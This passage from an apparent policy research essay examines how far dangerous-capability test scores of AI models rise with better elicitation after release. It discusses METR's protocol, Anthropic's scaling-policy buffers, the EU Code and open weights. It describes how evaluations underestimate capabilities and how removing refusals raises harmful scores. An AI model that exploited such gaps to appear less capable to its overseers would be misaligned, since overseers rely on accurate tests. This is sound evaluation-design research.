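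Some of those nine alarms look less false when the scores are close to the line. Google's co-mathematician, built mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48%, and solving one more problem would have brought it to 50%. The count also depends on where the line is. With the line at 40%, twelve first scores would have looked safe, and later results would have crossed the line in seven of those cases.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

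A margin of a fixed number of percentage points guards against different amounts of improvement depending on the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model scoring 40% has to raise its odds of success by half to reach it. If the threshold is 95%, a model scoring 85% has to more than triple its odds. If the threshold is 5%, a ten-point margin would flag every model, including one that solved nothing. A threshold that low is plausible, since an agent that succeeds at one professional hacking task in twenty may be well worth running many times.

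A margin that multiplies the odds fails differently, at scores of 0% and 100%. A score of 0% has odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by any factor, so the model passes however wide the margin is. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on buffer overflows with ten attempts, and because a perfect score has infinite odds, no factor could have covered it.

A tester can get around the zero by using an upper confidence limit instead of the score. If a model fails all of n tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

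u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

because a model with that success rate would fail all n tasks only one time in twenty. For 100 tasks the limit is about 3%, and a fivefold margin in odds raises it to 13%. For 12 tasks, the number of FrontierMath problems in McFadyen and colleagues' budget study, the limit is 22% and the same margin raises it to 59%. A model that solved none of the 12 would therefore still fail to clear a line at 50%.

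METR (2024) includes a similar precaution in its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the danger threshold, the developer must either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for early stopping. METR had found that success could vary a lot between runs of the same agent with the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero.

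Such limits account only for chance. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of biology questions because it refused to answer, and asking more questions would have produced more refusals.

### Measuring the margin in hours

Scores pile up at 0% or 100% when a test covers a narrow range of difficulty. METR's protocol spreads its tasks over seven levels, from 1–4 minutes of human work to 64–256 hours, with each level four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get L. The time horizon in hours is then

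H = 4^L / 60.

One of METR's examples is an agent that solves all of the shortest tasks, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and none at the longest two. Its overall score, L, is 3.34, and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. The score is still usable even though the agent fails every week-long task, because shorter tasks count too. A safety margin of one level means a fourfold longer horizon, wherever the model starts.

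AISI's larger token budget gives an idea of how large such a margin might need to be. It lengthened the best models' horizon sevenfold, or about 1.4 levels on METR's scale, though this conversion is rough because AISI calculates its horizons differently. METR also concedes that hours of human work are not a great measure of difficulty or danger, and it had not confirmed by experiment that the score rises smoothly with compute.

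### How long would the margin have to last?

Fifteen of the 20 gains were ten points or more. Eight of those appeared within three months of the model's release, and four more within seven months. OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6 Sol also came within months. The exceptions were GPT-4's gain on SWE-bench Lite, which took up to 17 months, and GPT-3's on MultiArith, which took two years.

These times show when somebody published a large gain, so they do not show when gains stop. People lose interest in an old model once a better one is available, and most of these models had successors within a year. Someone who applied everything learned since 2024 to GPT-4o today might find another large gain, but there is little reason to try.

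For a closed model, the margin only has to last until the next test, provided that test uses newer methods. Repeating the original few-shot prompt on GPT-3 every six months would have produced the same low score each time. To get a higher score, the testers had to notice how players of a text adventure game were prompting it.

### Can one figure serve every field?

The gains in the table differ too much to support a single safety margin. They range from 14 to 40 points in mathematics and puzzles, from 1 to 26 in software, and from −5 to 7 on factual questions. In hacking, they range from no clear gain for gpt-oss to 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Larger token budgets barely raised scores on medical questions.

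Automatic checking explains part of the pattern, but hacking tasks can also be checked automatically, and gpt-oss still gained almost nothing on them. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss as an agent and given it tools, whereas Meta had allowed GPT-4 Turbo only a one-line answer. The strength of the first test therefore matters at least as much as the field being tested.

None of the 20 pairs comes from biology, one of the fields that worries developers most. The main public evidence on biology is OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and much of the improvement from that fine-tuning came from removing refusals. An evaluator who used a margin from Olympiad proofs or grid puzzles for a biology test would be guessing.

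### Margins in published policies

METR's protocol has the evaluator adjust the measured score for what the model might reach after further scaling or "n months of elicitation effort", but gives no value for n. Its only firm number is a deliberately cautious bound of one hour. METR thought a model with a horizon below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. By AISI's measure, the best models' horizon is now about two hours even with a small token budget, so they probably no longer fall below the bound.

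Anthropic also once set a numerical safety margin. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure similar to compute-equivalent gain. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one good technique could have used up the buffer, but the gain from METR's own work on GPT-4 would have fitted easily within it.

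In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. It also explains that the company began to allow six months of accumulated post-training enhancements between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than better. Two of the largest gains in the table, both in hacking, appeared about seven months after release.

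Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept an allowance for capability gains after a model is assessed. It required a new full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better measure of that progress. Each assessment also had to include some "headroom" for later modification or theft, and an informal forecast of how far scores would rise before the next round. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

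That version required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, so it excused errors caused by such advances. Few of the methods in the table would qualify as surprising. Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger and a Python interpreter, which any security researcher would expect to have. Step-by-step prompting probably was a surprise in 2020, though, and it raised GPT-3's performance above what its first tests suggested.

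Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has neither the six-month allowance nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so a jump in an older model should appear in the next report. The rules for extra reports between these dates apply only when Anthropic deploys a more capable model, so a new scaffold that greatly improved an old model would not trigger a report by itself.

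The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires a safety margin but sets no figure. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the possibility that safeguards fail.

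The requirement to consider past accuracy is the most useful part, because it calls for a record like the table above. Developers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A developer could state in this report that it will reassess the model if anyone exceeds a given score on a named test. If the developer also made that statement public, outsiders could check a margin that would otherwise be vague.

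### Better tests or wider margins?

The Code treats under-elicitation and later improvement as separate reasons for a safety margin. They need different remedies, because testers can reduce under-elicitation by trying harder before release but cannot test techniques that do not exist yet.

Many of the documented gains look like under-elicitation. In six cases a model gained more than 30 points, counting GPT-4o twice because it gained that much on two tests. In four of the six, the first test left out something testers already knew how to provide, such as written reasoning, a way to run code, or a full view of each command's output. On SWE-bench Verified, CodeStory's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 29 points higher than the simplest scaffold's. Anthropic's own scaffold achieved 16 of those points, if all three used the same weights. Without that scaffold, a safety margin would have had to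 cover those 16 points too.

Better testing also restricts fewer models that really are weak. If the line is at 50%, a 40-point margin restricts every model that scores above 10%, whereas a stronger test restricts only those that turn out to be capable. The extra cost can be modest. Testing a model on AISI's hacking tasks with its larger budgets would cost several thousand dollars, and METR designed its whole protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

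METR has a good working rule that elicitation is sufficient when another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's score on the test tasks. It also tells evaluators to read the records of failed runs to see whether the task, the scoring or the scaffold was at fault. The token budget for each task should be worth at least twice what it would cost to have a human do it. For an eight-hour task at $50 an hour, that would be at least $800, far more than any of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost.

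However, a developer that intends to elicit a model's full capabilities can still fail to do so. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. The review came more than two years after Wei and colleagues' paper. Anthropic had also not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer that its policy then required.

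Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the policy change, an employee who had worked on the change said more precisely that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This is a good reason to keep a margin even when testers believe they have been thorough, although a company can rely on distance only while its models are still far from the thresholds.

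### A record made mostly of successes

The median gain of 20 points is a poor estimate of what happens when somebody tries to improve a model, because people don't publish the scaffolds that did nothing. If three failed attempts went unpublished for every gain of ten points or more in the table, the share of attempts with such a gain would fall from 15 in 20 (75%) to 15 in 65 (23%).

The bias toward reporting successes matters less for the largest gains. A safety margin has to withstand the best attempt, because anyone can copy a method that works, and failures elsewhere don't cancel GPT-4 Turbo's 71%. Some successes also stay hidden, as Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 nearly did. A company may keep a profitable scaffold to itself, and a criminal is unlikely to publish one.

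Selection also affects the choice of test. Researchers look for improvements where the first score seems too low, which is why Glazunov and Brand retested GPT-4 Turbo. Their result shows that one test was badly designed, and it would be a mistake to expect a 66-point gain from a well-designed one. Evaluators could best correct for this by choosing released models in advance, spending a fixed amount of effort on each, and publishing every result. METR's retests of GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 come closest to this, and none of them found a significant gain.

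### Do benchmark gains mean more harm?

Glazunov and Brand did not think their near-perfect scores made GPT-4 Turbo a serious threat to real software. An evaluator could conclude from this that jumps on benchmarks matter little and that a safety margin based on them would be too cautious.

If a model can score 100% on small programs with planted flaws and still pose little danger, then 50% on that test is the wrong place for the danger line. The developer needs harder tasks or a higher threshold, and should base the safety margin on how much scores on those tasks could rise. METR leaves the choice of danger line to threat modelling, which means working out what an agent would need to be able to do to cause a catastrophe.

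A margin in points also misses cheaper tokens and removed refusals, either of which can increase harm without any gain in ability.

### Do well-trained models have less left to find?

The small gains at the bottom of the table support this view because all but the two LLaMA results come from models that a developer had already post-trained well.

Several recent, well-trained models also made large gains, including Gemini 2.5 Pro on university-level proofs and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Training cannot help much if the test discards the model's reasoning after each move, as it did with Sol. The evidence for narrower safety margins is strongest for work that developers train models on heavily and test in realistic conditions, and software repair is the clearest example.

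A tester could use a model's performance on tasks that developers train it to do to set an upper bound on its ability at a dangerous task they do not train. If the model can reliably finish eight hours of programming, the tester might assume that with better elicitation it could also reliably finish eight hours of some other computer work. This assumption is cautious in most cases, but it does not cover abilities that depend on knowledge the model lacks.

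### Open weights have no next test

A developer that retests a closed model every six months needs a margin that covers six months of progress. If post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold a year, as Anthropic has informally estimated, the margin must cover a gain of about 1.7 times. A margin for open weights must cover progress indefinitely. Over five years, the same rate would produce a 243-fold gain, and SaferAI's central figure of tenfold a year would produce a 100,000-fold gain.

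Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that gains cannot compound like this indefinitely. Attackers also have little reason to work on an old open-weight model once a better one appears.

Under METR's protocol, a decision to release a model's weights must account for the fine-tuning that others might do. Under the EU Code, a developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk is no longer acceptable, but none of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded. For open weights, a strenuous attempt to elicit the model's most harmful capabilities before release, such as OpenAI's with gpt-oss, is more useful than a safety margin meant to cover a set number of months, because the developer has only one chance to act on the result.
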